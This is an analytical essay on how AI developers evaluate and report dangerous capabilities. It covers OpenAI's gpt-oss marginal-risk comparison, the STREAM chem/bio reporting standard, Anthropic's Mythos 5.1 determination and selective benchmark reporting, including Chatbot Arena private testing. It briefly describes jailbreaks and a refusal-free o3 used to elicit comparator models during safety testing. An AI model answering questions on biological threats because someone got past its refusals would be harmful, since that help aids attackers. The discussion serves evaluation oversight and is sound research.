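| ProtocolQA (errors in published lab protocols) | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek |
| Long-form questions on biological threats | Worse | Within noise of all three |
| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished lab protocols) | Worse | Significantly better |
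| Four tests run with SecureBio, on average | Similar | 3–5 points better than DeepSeek with browsing |

In cybersecurity, the study compared gpt-oss only with o3, and no version of gpt-oss beat it. Without hints, every model scored zero on the simulated computer networks, so those tests could not show any difference between the models.

OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was below High and that its marginal risk was small. It said these findings contributed to its decision to release the model. But it didn't say how large a lead over other open models would have counted as significant. Without something like the 5-point allowance in the example, readers can't tell what result would have failed.

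gpt-oss had its clearest lead on TroubleshootingBench, which uses procedures that aren't online and that experts wrote from their own laboratory work. Even before retraining, it did significantly better than the other open models. Every model scored below 36.4%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. These results support the claim that gpt-oss was below High, but weaken the claim that it didn't advance what open models could do.

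OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) emphasises that on most tests another open model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. That model may differ from test to test. This comparison is fair if attackers can switch between models, as they often can.

The model card also puts o3 ahead on the tacit knowledge test, whereas Wallace and colleagues found the retrained gpt-oss a point ahead. The paper used a near-final version of gpt-oss and the card used the released one, so both results can be right, but a lead that reverses this easily deserves no weight. A year later, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cited the same test as a sign of how far open models had caught up, with gpt-oss 1.2 points behind OpenAI's closed model and other open models comparable. Those figures alone don't show that gpt-oss had a clear lead on TroubleshootingBench.

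### Unequal tests and a moving list

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they underestimated what the open comparators could do at worst, because those models didn't get the retraining or the same tools as gpt-oss. They argue that most differences favoured gpt-oss, so a comparator that still outperformed it really was more capable. This is right, and it makes the conclusion about open models more cautious. But nobody knows the size of the real gap, since DeepSeek might have matched or overtaken gpt-oss after the same retraining.

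OpenAI used jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, to make the comparison models answer questions about biological threats. OpenAI mentioned this in the accompanying paper and in the current web version of the model card, but not in the original PDF's description of how the testing differed.

The comparison with o3 is less cautious. In the biology tests, OpenAI used a version of o3 without refusals as an upper limit on what an attacker could get by jailbreaking the public version or splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking parts. This version is useful for marking a level of capability, but using it as a baseline for marginal risk assumes attackers already have a model they can't download, which makes a new open model look less important than it is.

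Wallace and colleagues also compared the models only on test scores, though they note that ease of use could matter. The larger gpt-oss model fits on a single 80GB graphics processor. If a comparison model with the same score needed many such processors, gpt-oss would give a small group of attackers an advantage that the scores don't measure.

What mattered most was when OpenAI chose the models to compare with. At first it mainly used DeepSeek R1-0528. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, found that the retrained gpt-oss generally did better than DeepSeek, which had not been retrained. OpenAI added Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking after they were released, and concluded that gpt-oss didn't significantly advance the state of the art. Including them was correct, because attackers could download them too. But the estimated marginal risk fell during the study because other companies had released models,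 and OpenAI doesn't say whether it would have released gpt-oss if DeepSeek had still been the best comparator. SecureBio finished its tests before the two newer models appeared, so the outside evidence covers only the comparison with DeepSeek, in which gpt-oss did better.

### What the methodology reviewers could question

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, a researcher who studies AI hacking, to review its retraining method. OpenAI explains in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it made more sense to ask for a review than for independent tests, because few organisations outside the major AI labs have the infrastructure to repeat such work. That is a good reason not to repeat the retraining, but it applies much less to tests of the comparison models. Anyone can download those models, although some of the test questions are confidential.

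METR (2025) received an early draft of the paper, a description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of tests. The draft's preliminary results and the transcripts came from o4-mini, another OpenAI model, retrained for the purpose. METR could also question the researchers in a one-hour session. OpenAI accepted only recommendations about elicitation or additional tests that were relevant to catastrophic risk and feasible within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release gpt-oss.

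The three reviewers made 22 recommendations and marked 12 as urgent. OpenAI says it acted on 11, including nine of the urgent ones. It added training data on correcting laboratory protocols, updated a virology test, clarified its assumptions about attackers and reported refusals separately from other failures. METR made 17 of the recommendations and says OpenAI reported adopting nine of them. METR's own table lists eight as adopted, perhaps because METR counted one as only partly addressed.

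In response to the review, OpenAI also added a new test of protocol troubleshooting with uncontaminated questions, evidently TroubleshootingBench. Its result fits OpenAI's conclusion about open models less well than any other, but OpenAI published it. This is some evidence that the company didn't choose its tests to make the gap look small.

OpenAI declined three urgent recommendations and gave reasons:

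- It didn't apply best-of-N scaffolding, which selects from several attempts, to every test, because partial experiments suggested little further gain.
- It kept ProtocolQA in its criteria despite the test's imperfect coverage of real troubleshooting, because removing it would have left a major gap.
- It didn't calculate a combined score for closed and open models that took account of the closed models' refusals, because closed models already answered nearly all of its harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks.

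The proposal for a combined score is the closest to an objection to the comparison itself. Suppose a closed model solves 70 of the 100 steps in an attack and refuses the other 30, while an open model solves only 50 steps, 15 of them among those 30. The open model scores 20 points lower, but an attacker who has both can solve 85 steps instead of 70. OpenAI is probably right that its tests would have revealed little about this gain, but that also means they couldn't measure one of the main ways an open model might add risk.

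In the other recommendations that METR or OpenAI describes, reviewers don't question the choice of open comparators or ask for more effort in eliciting their capabilities. Most of these recommendations concern gpt-oss itself. Neither account describes all 22 recommendations, so a reviewer may have raised the point without readers knowing. OpenAI does say that the browsing setup for DeepSeek "introduced some uncertainty" in SecureBio's separate testing, and it ran follow-up comparisons itself. The review is decent evidence that OpenAI tried hard to bring out dangerous capabilities in gpt-oss, but it provides little evidence about whether OpenAI chose and tested the comparators well.

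METR's remaining concern was the definition of High. The older o3 had already beaten expert baselines on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA, so a great deal depended on that test and on where OpenAI set the threshold for High. When METR asked for clear criteria, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" but didn't share them, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them. Without that information, readers can't check how far o3 was below High, though they can check that gpt-oss mostly scored below o3.

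OpenAI also had the right to approve METR's account before publication. METR says this didn't change its conclusions, but METR removed a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper because OpenAI considered drafts confidential. An outsider would need to see such differences to tell whether a developer had changed its criteria after seeing results.

### When every developer cites the others

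The case for judging a model by its marginal risk is strong when the model only repeats what people can already get cheaply and easily, because withholding it protects almost nobody. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes this argument, but adds that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing ones. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also favours marginal thresholds for risks that exist without AI, such as cyberattacks. It says the increase should be measured in absolute terms, since 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more from shark attacks.

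But small increases add up. Suppose a score of 80 would be dangerous, the best existing model scores 58, and each new release adds 4 points. Every release stays within a 5-point allowance, and the sixth scores 82. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this kind of comparison between open-weight releases a slippery slope. Wallace and colleagues give the same warning in their own study and say developers should also consider absolute risk.

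*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* traces the problem to the baseline. A pre-AI baseline, such as the technology of 2023, is fixed, while a post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available and rises as more dangerous ones are released. The paper finds that developers are inconsistent about which they use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that European transport regulation has a similar rule that a new system must not introduce more risk than the state of the art. The rule is good if existing systems are acceptably safe, which nobody has established for frontier AI. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that companies could each behave recklessly because they expect their competitors to.

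The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* argues that with only three to ten frontier developers, one developer's marginal risk would be about a third to a tenth of the total. If the total is an unacceptable chance of human extinction, a tenth of it probably is too.

In October 2025, Williams and colleagues found that at least six of 13 published company frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors. OpenAI's framework allowed it to relax safeguards if another developer released a High-capability model without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to judge that relaxing them didn't meaningfully increase overall risk, and it promised to disclose the change and stay more protective than the other developer. Anthropic had a similar clause and said it would push for US regulation if it used it. Google DeepMind had deleted a line that made its precautions depend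 partly on whether others adopted similar ones, but it could still lower security for a model if less secure public models were at least as capable. Meta asked whether its model would "uniquely enable" a threat, so its threshold depended on the risk the model added. Microsoft and Amazon compared their models with other available tools. Companies have since revised some of these frameworks, and the EU has its own rule on similarly safe models.

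OpenAI's conditions answer part of the objection, because the company couldn't quietly match a careless competitor. But they set no minimum level of safeguards, so if the competitor has almost none, OpenAI could stay more protective with very few. Williams and colleagues also doubt that a company can reliably judge a competitor's capabilities and safeguards, much of which it can't see. Even if it judges both correctly, a second poorly protected model still adds risk, because some harms grow with the number of users. OpenAI didn't need this clause for gpt-oss, which it had judged to be below High.

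Since the 2025 comparison, developers including those behind DeepSeek and Kimi have released stronger open-weight models. A company releasing one today would have to compare it with those and with gpt-oss, which OpenAI had itself justified partly by comparison with earlier models. Developers could show how the baseline rises over time by reporting a new model's increase over both the best current model and a fixed earlier one. If the best open model of 2023 had scored 20 on the invented test, the new model, with 60 points, would be 2 points above the current best and 40 above the 2023 model.

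## Chemical and biological risk reports checked against a reporting standard

When OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o3, it relied on its own earlier judgement that o3 was below the High level in biology. It had given readers little information to check that judgement. When it released o3 in April 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, but it didn't say which test results would have shown that they had crossed that threshold. Later that year, a group of researchers proposed a standard list of what developers should report about such tests.

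### What developers have to report

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting benchmarks of chemical and biological capability. STREAM stands for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports", and a model report is another name for a system card. The eight authors include staff of METR, SecureBio, Stanford University and GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. SecureBio also makes a virology test that several developers use, so it has a stake in how they report that test.

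Three of STREAM's authors separately extended an earlier checklist by their colleague Luca Righetti, then merged their drafts. They took comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. To see whether different readers would reach the same scores, they had five people apply a near-final version to two real reports, then reworded criteria in response. The authors made the final decisions, so STREAM is a proposal that companies commented on but did not agree to follow.

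| Category | Criteria | What the developer has to report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The threat each test bears on, the scores that would show a capability to be present or absent, and an example item with an answer |
| Test construction and scoring | 9 | The number and type of items, how the answer key was made and checked, and who or what graded the answers |
| Elicitation | 3 | The model version, the safeguards switched on, and the prompts, tools and computing limits |
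| Model performance | 3 | Typical or best scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other test conditions |
| Baselines | 5 | Who the human participants were, how they took the test and how they scored, or why there were none and what replaced them |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion and its evidence, what would overturn it, predictions for the near future, the time allowed for interpreting results before deployment, and notable disagreements |

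For each criterion, a developer gets half a point for meeting the minimum, one point for meeting the fuller requirement, and nothing for missing the minimum. Some criteria are alternatives. For example, those about human graders don't apply to tests marked by computer.

For a rule-out evaluation, the most important criterion covers which scores would show that a capability is present or absent. For full credit, the developer must state these score ranges, justify them, and say whether it set them before or after running the test. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical multiple-choice test on which novices score 60%. A model that scores below 60% very probably lacks expert skill in the laboratory, because answering the questions is much easier than doing the work. A higher score is only minor evidence that the model has the skill, so more testing is needed.

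A developer that fixes a threshold in advance can still choose which score to compare with it. In another of their illustrations, an imaginary model averages 47.3% and scores 68.8% in its best run. With better supporting software, more compute and the best of five answers, its average rises to 63.7%. If the 60% threshold applied to this model, the developer could rule out the capability using the first average but not using either of the other two figures. The developer therefore also has to report how it elicited each score and why it chose the average or the maximum.

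The information has to be in the model report. A developer gets no credit for a human baseline that appears only in the paper that introduced the test, since few readers will look it up. Developers may leave out hazardous details without losing points if they share those details with an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that party. STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a badly designed test can earn full marks if the developer describes it well enough for readers to see what is wrong with it. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the scores to judge whether a model is safe.

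### Scoring real passages

Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 includes the results of a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. The criterion on example items requires a report to print at least one question and a sample answer, with sensitive parts redacted if necessary. For full credit, the report must also state whether the question is typical of the test in difficulty and relevance. Anthropic's report prints no question, so it scores zero on this criterion.

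Without an example question, readers can't tell whether the test requires facts or planning, or whether a vague answer would pass. Publishing one of the 33 questions carries little contamination risk, because it could add at most about three percentage points to a later score and the developer could drop it from the test.

The score is less clear for a passage in OpenAI's report on o3. OpenAI wrote that it had chosen the version of SecureBio's virology test in which the model picks a single answer. That disclosure meets the minimum for the criterion on answer formats, which earns half a point. For full credit, a developer has to identify and justify any departure from the method the test's designer recommends. SecureBio recommends a harder version, in which the model has to find all the correct answers, but it published that recommendation after OpenAI's report came out. One reader might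 withhold the other half-point because OpenAI didn't explain how its choice of format affected the result, while another might think it unfair to expect OpenAI to mention advice SecureBio hadn't yet published.

The format strongly affected the scores. On the single-answer version, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, which suggests no progress. When SecureBio later ran its recommended version, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. OpenAI had also used an early edition of the test with slightly different questions, so the format may not explain all of the difference. Still, a reader who saw only the first pair of scores would have missed an improvement in a capability that OpenAI was trying to rule out.

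### Three reports from spring 2025

These passages come from *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025), which compared OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro using STREAM. The developers released all three before STREAM existed, so they were not ignoring it. The reports were also among the most detailed of their time. Some other companies had published nothing for their best models, or too little to score.

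For most tests, two of the three researchers scored each criterion separately and wrote down their reasons. All three then met to settle disagreements, usually by consensus and occasionally by majority vote. Only one researcher made the initial assessment of the Gemini report. The team sent the results to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finalising the scores. All three researchers had helped to write STREAM, and they acknowledge that reasonable people could score some passages differently.

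| Report | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long-form questions on biological threats | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Its best-documented tests | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-documented tests | 5 of 19 |

These counts are generous because a criterion that earned half a point counts the same as one that earned a full point. OpenAI's 11 criteria for ProtocolQA could be worth anywhere from 5.5 to 11 points out of 20.

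Reed and colleagues also took the best score any of the three companies achieved on each criterion. By that measure, 16 of the 23 criteria were at least partly met, eight of them fully. A company could therefore improve its report a good deal just by including the kinds of detail its rivals already publish. For the virology test, for example, Google DeepMind was the only company to give confidence intervals but also the only one to leave out human scores.

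Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it was good enough to worry about. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The virology comparison isn't quite fair, because the experts took a harder version of the test than the model did. But even if the experts were ahead on that test, readers would still get a very different impression than they got from the company's chart.

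There were seven criteria that no company met. The most important gaps were example items, full details of elicitation, and a concrete statement of what evidence would have changed the company's conclusion. Reed and colleagues suggest that companies may have left out elicitation details because these could help attackers or competitors. A company with that concern could show everything to an outside body and publish that body's verdict. Secrecy is a weaker reason for not stating what would change the conclusion, because a sentence such as "we would have reached a different view if the model had matched experts on two of these tests" reveals nothing about weapons.

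They also thought reports were becoming more detailed, and recommended repeating the comparison for newer models. In 2026, the research institute Simula did a similar exercise in *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, comparing that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It assessed how transparent and verifiable the documents were, but did not test the models. More general templates have also followed, including *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which lists STREAM among its predecessors.

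### The threshold o3 was close to

A critique published in 2025 argued that reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic mostly don't support the companies' claims that their models lack dangerous capabilities, especially in biology and cybersecurity.

OpenAI published four biology results for o3. It noted that one test was close to its ceiling, and on the others o3 matched or beat human experts. Scores this high can't rule out a capability the way low scores might. OpenAI may have believed that a novice needs much more than good answers to written questions. That would be a reasonable argument, but OpenAI didn't make it or say what further result would have persuaded it that o3 was dangerous.

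The critique found different gaps at the other two companies. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not "consistently or completely" help with the main obstacles to building a weapon, but its evidence was six multiple-choice results and a mention of open-ended testing by experts. Anthropic published thresholds for many of its tests, but mostly didn't explain what they meant or which ones it had used to decide that Claude Sonnet 4, the smaller of two new models, was safe enough for weaker safeguards. It repeatedly noted that Sonnet 4 was less capable than the larger model, Opus 4. But Anthropic thought Opus 4 might be over the threshold for stronger safeguards, so a somewhat weaker model could be over it too.

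The critic also accused the companies of weak elicitation. On a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for an earlier Claude model, though METR had already got 0.51 from the same model. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its own AI research test, then about 0.72 after rescoring to allow several attempts. The critic admitted to cherry-picking these examples, explaining that the companies had published too little for a systematic survey. The examples show that poor elicitation can greatly lower a score, but not how often it does, and none of them comes from biology.

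One reader replied that it was naive to expect companies to volunteer unfavourable evidence, but that outsiders could at least cross-check the claims on public models. Such checks work for some tests but less well in biology, where some tests are private and a released model may refuse the questions.

A better defence of the companies is that they judge the evidence as a whole. Reed and colleagues accept that there can be good reasons for this, since nobody yet knows how much weight each test deserves, and fixed thresholds could force a bad decision. They propose that developers publish, in advance, an indicative set of results that would suggest higher risk, and stay free to revise it. I think this answers the objection, because OpenAI could have kept its discretion over o3 and still told readers what kind of result would have worried it.

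Within months of its "on the cusp" warning, OpenAI was treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. In that sense the warning was a useful forecast, which earns credit under STREAM. But OpenAI kept its thresholds private, so readers could not see what distinguished the new model from o3.

### The determination for Claude Mythos 5.1

By September 2026, Anthropic was treating several of its models as able to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make known chemical or biological weapons. It could no longer argue that the models lacked this ability, so it relied on safeguards against that threat. It still argued that its models lacked the ability needed for novel weapons, which its February 2026 Risk Report had already treated as a separate threat. A model crosses the threshold for novel weapons, called CB-2, if a well-resourced team could use it in place of the extremely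 specialised experts needed to design and deploy one. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 had not crossed this threshold.

Outside reviewers assessed this conclusion later that month, using only public evidence. They agreed that Mythos 5.1 was unlikely to have crossed the threshold, but complained about how much of the case readers had to take on trust.

Anthropic's case depended mostly on sessions in which people, some of them experts, worked with the model and judged its strategic sense, ideas and technical guidance. The reviewers thought fewer than ten experts might have taken part, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. Three people can notice serious weaknesses in a model's advice, but they are too few to represent expert opinion reliably. If three experts drawn at random from a large field all judged a model inadequate, as many as 63% of the field could still disagree,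 at 95% confidence. If ten experts all agreed, the upper limit would be 26%.

The reviewers also questioned an automated test in computational biology. Anthropic told its human participants to spend no more than two to three hours on the task. It gave the model two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens, the chunks of text that companies use to measure and price a model's work. The reviewers estimated that the humans had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. They priced the tokens at about $50 and a researcher's time at $150–250 an hour. At those rates, the humans' time alone cost $300–750, or 6 to 15 times as much as the tokens, so the reviewers' estimate must have included something else, perhaps the computing equipment.

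The exact ratio matters less than whether a bigger allowance would have raised the model's score. The threshold concerns well-resourced teams, which wouldn't stop at $50. The reviewers asked Anthropic to raise the limit, publish how the score changes with compute, or justify the limit it chose. A graph of scores against compute would be the most useful of these, because readers could see whether the gains had flattened out. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing both sets of limits, because the reviewers couldn't have raised this objection otherwise.

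The reviewers were most concerned about the lack of outside checking. For other risks, Anthropic had given outsiders a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 to assess, and it cites METR's findings in support of its own. It disclosed no such assessment for chemical and biological weapons. The reviewers inferred that Anthropic hadn't asked anyone to do one. They are probably right, but Anthropic could have commissioned an assessment without mentioning it. They wanted an outside party either to verify the most important claims or to assess the risk independently, because the evidence was largely subjective and Anthropic had become less confident in its own assessment.

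They proposed that, at a minimum, an assessor should see all the non-public data behind the decision, ask the company follow-up questions and publish a conclusion. They cited SecureBio's report on a recent Anthropic risk report as a description of how this could work. The proposed access resembles what METR (2026) had when it reviewed the automated research argument. An assessor with this access could find out how many experts took part, read what each of them wrote and judge whether Anthropic's summary was fair. METR's experience with the staff survey suggests asking for the original responses, because a missing answer can go unnoticed in a summary. But someone would have to run the model again to learn whether it could have done better with more computing power.

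### Selection in a fully documented report

STREAM makes some kinds of selective reporting harder. A developer that uses only part of a test has to say how it chose the items. It also has to state which versions of the model it tested and whether it tried other conditions, such as different tools or weaker safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues include this last requirement partly to discourage cherry-picking.

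None of the 28 criteria requires developers to list every test they ran. Suppose a company runs six biology tests and its model beats the experts on three. The company publishes only the other three and documents them perfectly, so it gets full marks. A rival with the same results publishes all six with half the required detail and gets half marks, although its report is more informative about the risk because it shows that the model beat experts on three tests.

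Scoring each test separately could reward a company for leaving tests out. OpenAI at least partly met 55% of the applicable criteria for ProtocolQA and 36% for the long-form questions, an average of about 46%. If it had left the long-form questions out of its report, its average would have risen to 55% and readers would have known less. Nothing suggests that OpenAI has done this, and STREAM doesn't propose ranking companies by such an average, but a ranking of that kind would give companies an incentive to report fewer tests.

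STREAM also covers only benchmarks, which can be a minority of the evidence. In the model cards that Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* examined, benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Epoch AI found that the model cards gave too little information about the other evaluations for readers to interpret the results. STREAM does not currently cover the expert sessions that most influenced the conclusion about Mythos 5.1, so Anthropic could have met every criterion without making that evidence any easier to check.

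Some revealing disclosures concern lapses in safeguards rather than capability tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic disclosed this lapse itself in its August 2026 Risk Report, along with the results of its own check for misuse. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to search the human side of the chats for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the other 62 and a random 30 of the safety tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

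Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this, since outsiders would probably never have found out. But reading flagged transcripts can only reveal false alarms. To estimate how much Sonnet 5 missed, someone would have to read a random sample of the chats it didn't flag.

A single report can't show readers what has changed since the last one, either. The Next Web also reports that Anthropic reworded its novel-weapons threshold in August, from whether a model could "significantly help" to whether it could "functionally substitute" for expertise. A model could do the first without the second, so the same test results might cross the old threshold and stay under the new one. Anthropic may have had a good reason, as "significantly help" is vague and could cover any competent assistant. But someone who applied STREAM only to the Mythos 5.1 card in September would check whether Anthropic had explained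 its conclusion under the new wording, and would have no reason to ask what it would have concluded under the old one.

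## Detecting selective benchmark reporting across model releases

A developer can meet every STREAM criterion and still leave out its most worrying tests. A reader who suspects this has to check earlier releases, rivals' reports and tests run by outsiders. These sources seldom show that a developer hid a bad result, but they can show where to look for one. The reader can also use simple arithmetic to work out how much a developer could gain by hiding a bad result.

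### How much selection can change a result

In an inability argument, the lowest score is the most favourable result. Suppose a company has several equally valid benchmarks for one dangerous capability, and each measures the model's true level with an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The score on a benchmark chosen in advance equals the true level on average. The lowest of five scores is about 5.8 points below the true level on average, and the lowest of ten is about 7.7 points below. If a model's true level is 55, its lowest score on ten benchmarks would typically be about 47, below a threshold of 50.

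The effect is just as large when each test gives only a pass or fail. If a dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it will pass at least one with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The company could then publish only that test and report every detail of it correctly.

Tests of the same capability usually share some of their errors, which leaves less room for selection. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the average gain from picking the lowest score is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.5, the lowest of ten scores falls about 5.4 points below the true level on average, instead of 7.7. The chance that at least one of the ten pass-or-fail tests wrongly clears the model drops from 89% to about 62%, and would be 20% if the tests always agreed.

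But correlation also makes full disclosure less useful. The average of ten results with independent errors has a standard deviation of 1.6 points, compared with 3.7 when the errors have a correlation of 0.5. If weak elicitation lowers all ten scores, publishing all ten won't correct the mistake.

Corrections for running many tests can also favour an inability claim. Lawrence Chan's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024) describes an OpenAI study of whether GPT-4 helped people plan a biological attack. OpenAI divided the work into five stages. Students did better with GPT-4 on three of them and experts on all five. OpenAI reported no significant effect after applying a correction that treated the stages as unrelated hypotheses and made the threshold for statistical significance five times stricter. Chan argues that the stages were parts of one task and that their combined effect was significant.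 The correction reduces false positives but makes real effects easier to miss, which is the worse mistake in a safety argument.

### What developers highlight at launch

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) examines which benchmarks 11 developers advertised in 2025. Its dataset, Benchmarking-Cultures-25, covers 231 benchmarks and 139 model releases. Of these benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) were used by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. The most popular benchmark, the mathematics test AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the release announcements.

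The researchers read each release's main announcement, usually a press release or company blog post, and recorded by hand every benchmark named in it. The announcements for 27 of the 139 releases had none. The researchers merged variants of a benchmark unless the variants tested something fundamentally different, and in the analysis they counted different sizes of the same model as one release. One researcher labelled the benchmarks by what their creators claimed to measure, and the other two reviewed the labels. The labels involve judgement, but the figures on fragmentation don't depend on them.

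Inconsistent labels also make releases harder to compare. LiveCodeBench is a coding test, but only 53.7% of announcements presented it as one. Some developers called it a test of reasoning, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". A reader who compared only the coding sections of two announcements could think a developer had dropped the test when it had only relabelled it.

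These figures show fragmentation but not intent. Some of it has ordinary causes. For example, 28.1% of the benchmarks came out in 2025, so rivals had little time to adopt them. Developers had also helped create 36 of the benchmarks they used, and competitors may not have wanted to advertise results on those. Baack and colleagues call the highlighted benchmarks "flexible narrative devices". That interpretation is plausible, but the dataset records only what developers advertised, so the counts alone can't distinguish a developer that hid a poor score from one that never ran the test.

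The study also left out system cards, where most safety results appear, and found no safety benchmarks in the announcements. It therefore doesn't measure how selectively developers report dangerous capabilities. It does show that omissions are common, so a single omission is weak evidence of concealment. In an invented example, a developer with nothing to hide drops a given benchmark 40% of the time, and one with a bad result always drops it. A reader who thought there was a 10% chance of a bad result should raise that to only about 22% after seeing the omission.

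### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Outsiders have at least once caught companies testing models in private, on the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena. Its users type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores using the Bradley–Terry statistical model, in which the difference between two scores determines how often one model should beat the other. A model with a 50-point lead should win about 57% of the time, ignoring ties.

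*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) investigated which companies were testing unreleased models on Chatbot Arena. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company that competed on the leaderboard. In November 2024, Cohere had asked the organisers why one of its models appeared so rarely, and learned in the discussions that followed that some companies were privately testing several variants.

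Between January and March 2025, the researchers ran a script that collected 5,864 match-ups and asked the models to identify themselves. The site discards votes when a model reveals its identity, so this shouldn't have affected the rankings. From the answers, the researchers attributed 27 private variants to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, ten to Google and seven to Amazon. A smaller search of the site's vision leaderboard found another 16 from Meta, bringing the company's total to 43.

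The method can misidentify models. Experimental systems run by the leaderboard's organisers gave answers identifying them as ChatGPT, and some of the Meta attributions rest on a single answer. The method can also miss models. The researchers could not identify the owners of 14 others, and they found six private variants from Cohere, while the organisers later counted nine over a somewhat longer period. Still, a few misidentified models would not change the finding that Meta tested many variants.

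The researchers never saw the private scores, so they don't know whether Meta released its highest-scoring variant, but they showed how much choosing that variant could raise the reported score. If F(x) is the chance that one variant scores below x, the chance that all N variants do is F(x)ᴺ, which is smaller whenever F(x) is strictly between 0 and 1. The best of several scores is therefore higher on average than a single score. In their simulation, testing 20 variants raised the expected best score by about 50 points, though a summary box in the paper still gives 100 points for ten variants.

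In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objected that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. It put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the effect would disappear as new votes came in.

Much of this disagreement comes from different assumptions about the variants. With 3,000 votes, the random error in a score has a standard deviation of about 6.3 points. If all 50 variants are equally good, the highest score will be about 14 points too high on average, close to LMArena's figure. Singh and colleagues get 17.7 from an approximation that overestimates the gain for 50 variants. If the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the winner will score about 47 points above the average variant. About 43 of those points reflect a real advantage with the site's voters, and about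 four are luck. New votes will remove the luck, as LMArena says, but a company that tried 50 variants will keep the rest of its advantage over one that tried a single model.

The same distinction applies to safety tests. If a developer tests 50 variants for hacking skill and releases the weakest, that variant's low score may mostly reflect low skill. If it runs 50 equally valid tests on one model and publishes the lowest score, the gap between that score and the model's true skill is entirely error. In the first case, the score is useful only if it comes from the variant the developer releases. With Llama 4, Meta entered one version on a leaderboard and released another to the public. In a statement that the blogger Simon Willison (2025) reproduced, the leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the version it entered was customised to appeal to human voters. They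 added the public version separately.

Singh and colleagues also tried multiple submissions themselves, entering two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling the organisers. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied, correctly, that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was within the expected noise. Judging by those intervals, two identical models would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time. But a company can exploit this noise by entering several copies and publishing the highest score. Singh and colleagues also entered two different variants of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

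Private testing can also help a company train for the leaderboard, because the company sees users' prompts. When the researchers made Arena data 70% of a small model's fine-tuning mix, its win rate on a test built from Arena prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its score on a general knowledge test slipped from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena objects that this experiment used 500 fixed questions and an AI judge instead of human voters, so it doesn't measure the gain on the leaderboard itself.

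### What the leaderboard changed

LMArena denied that it had a secret policy and said it had published its rules for unreleased models in March 2024. Its *Chatbot Arena Policy* did describe anonymous testing before release. But in its reply LMArena promised to say explicitly that companies could test multiple variants, which suggests the earlier rules hadn't made this clear. Private testing was common, and LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counted more than 300 pre-release tests alongside more than 400 public models.

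LMArena's September 2025 rules explicitly allow multiple variants. If the votes for a model came from before its release, LMArena now marks the model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. It also publishes a list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had found 205 public models that rarely appeared in match-ups any more, while the site listed only 47 as retired.

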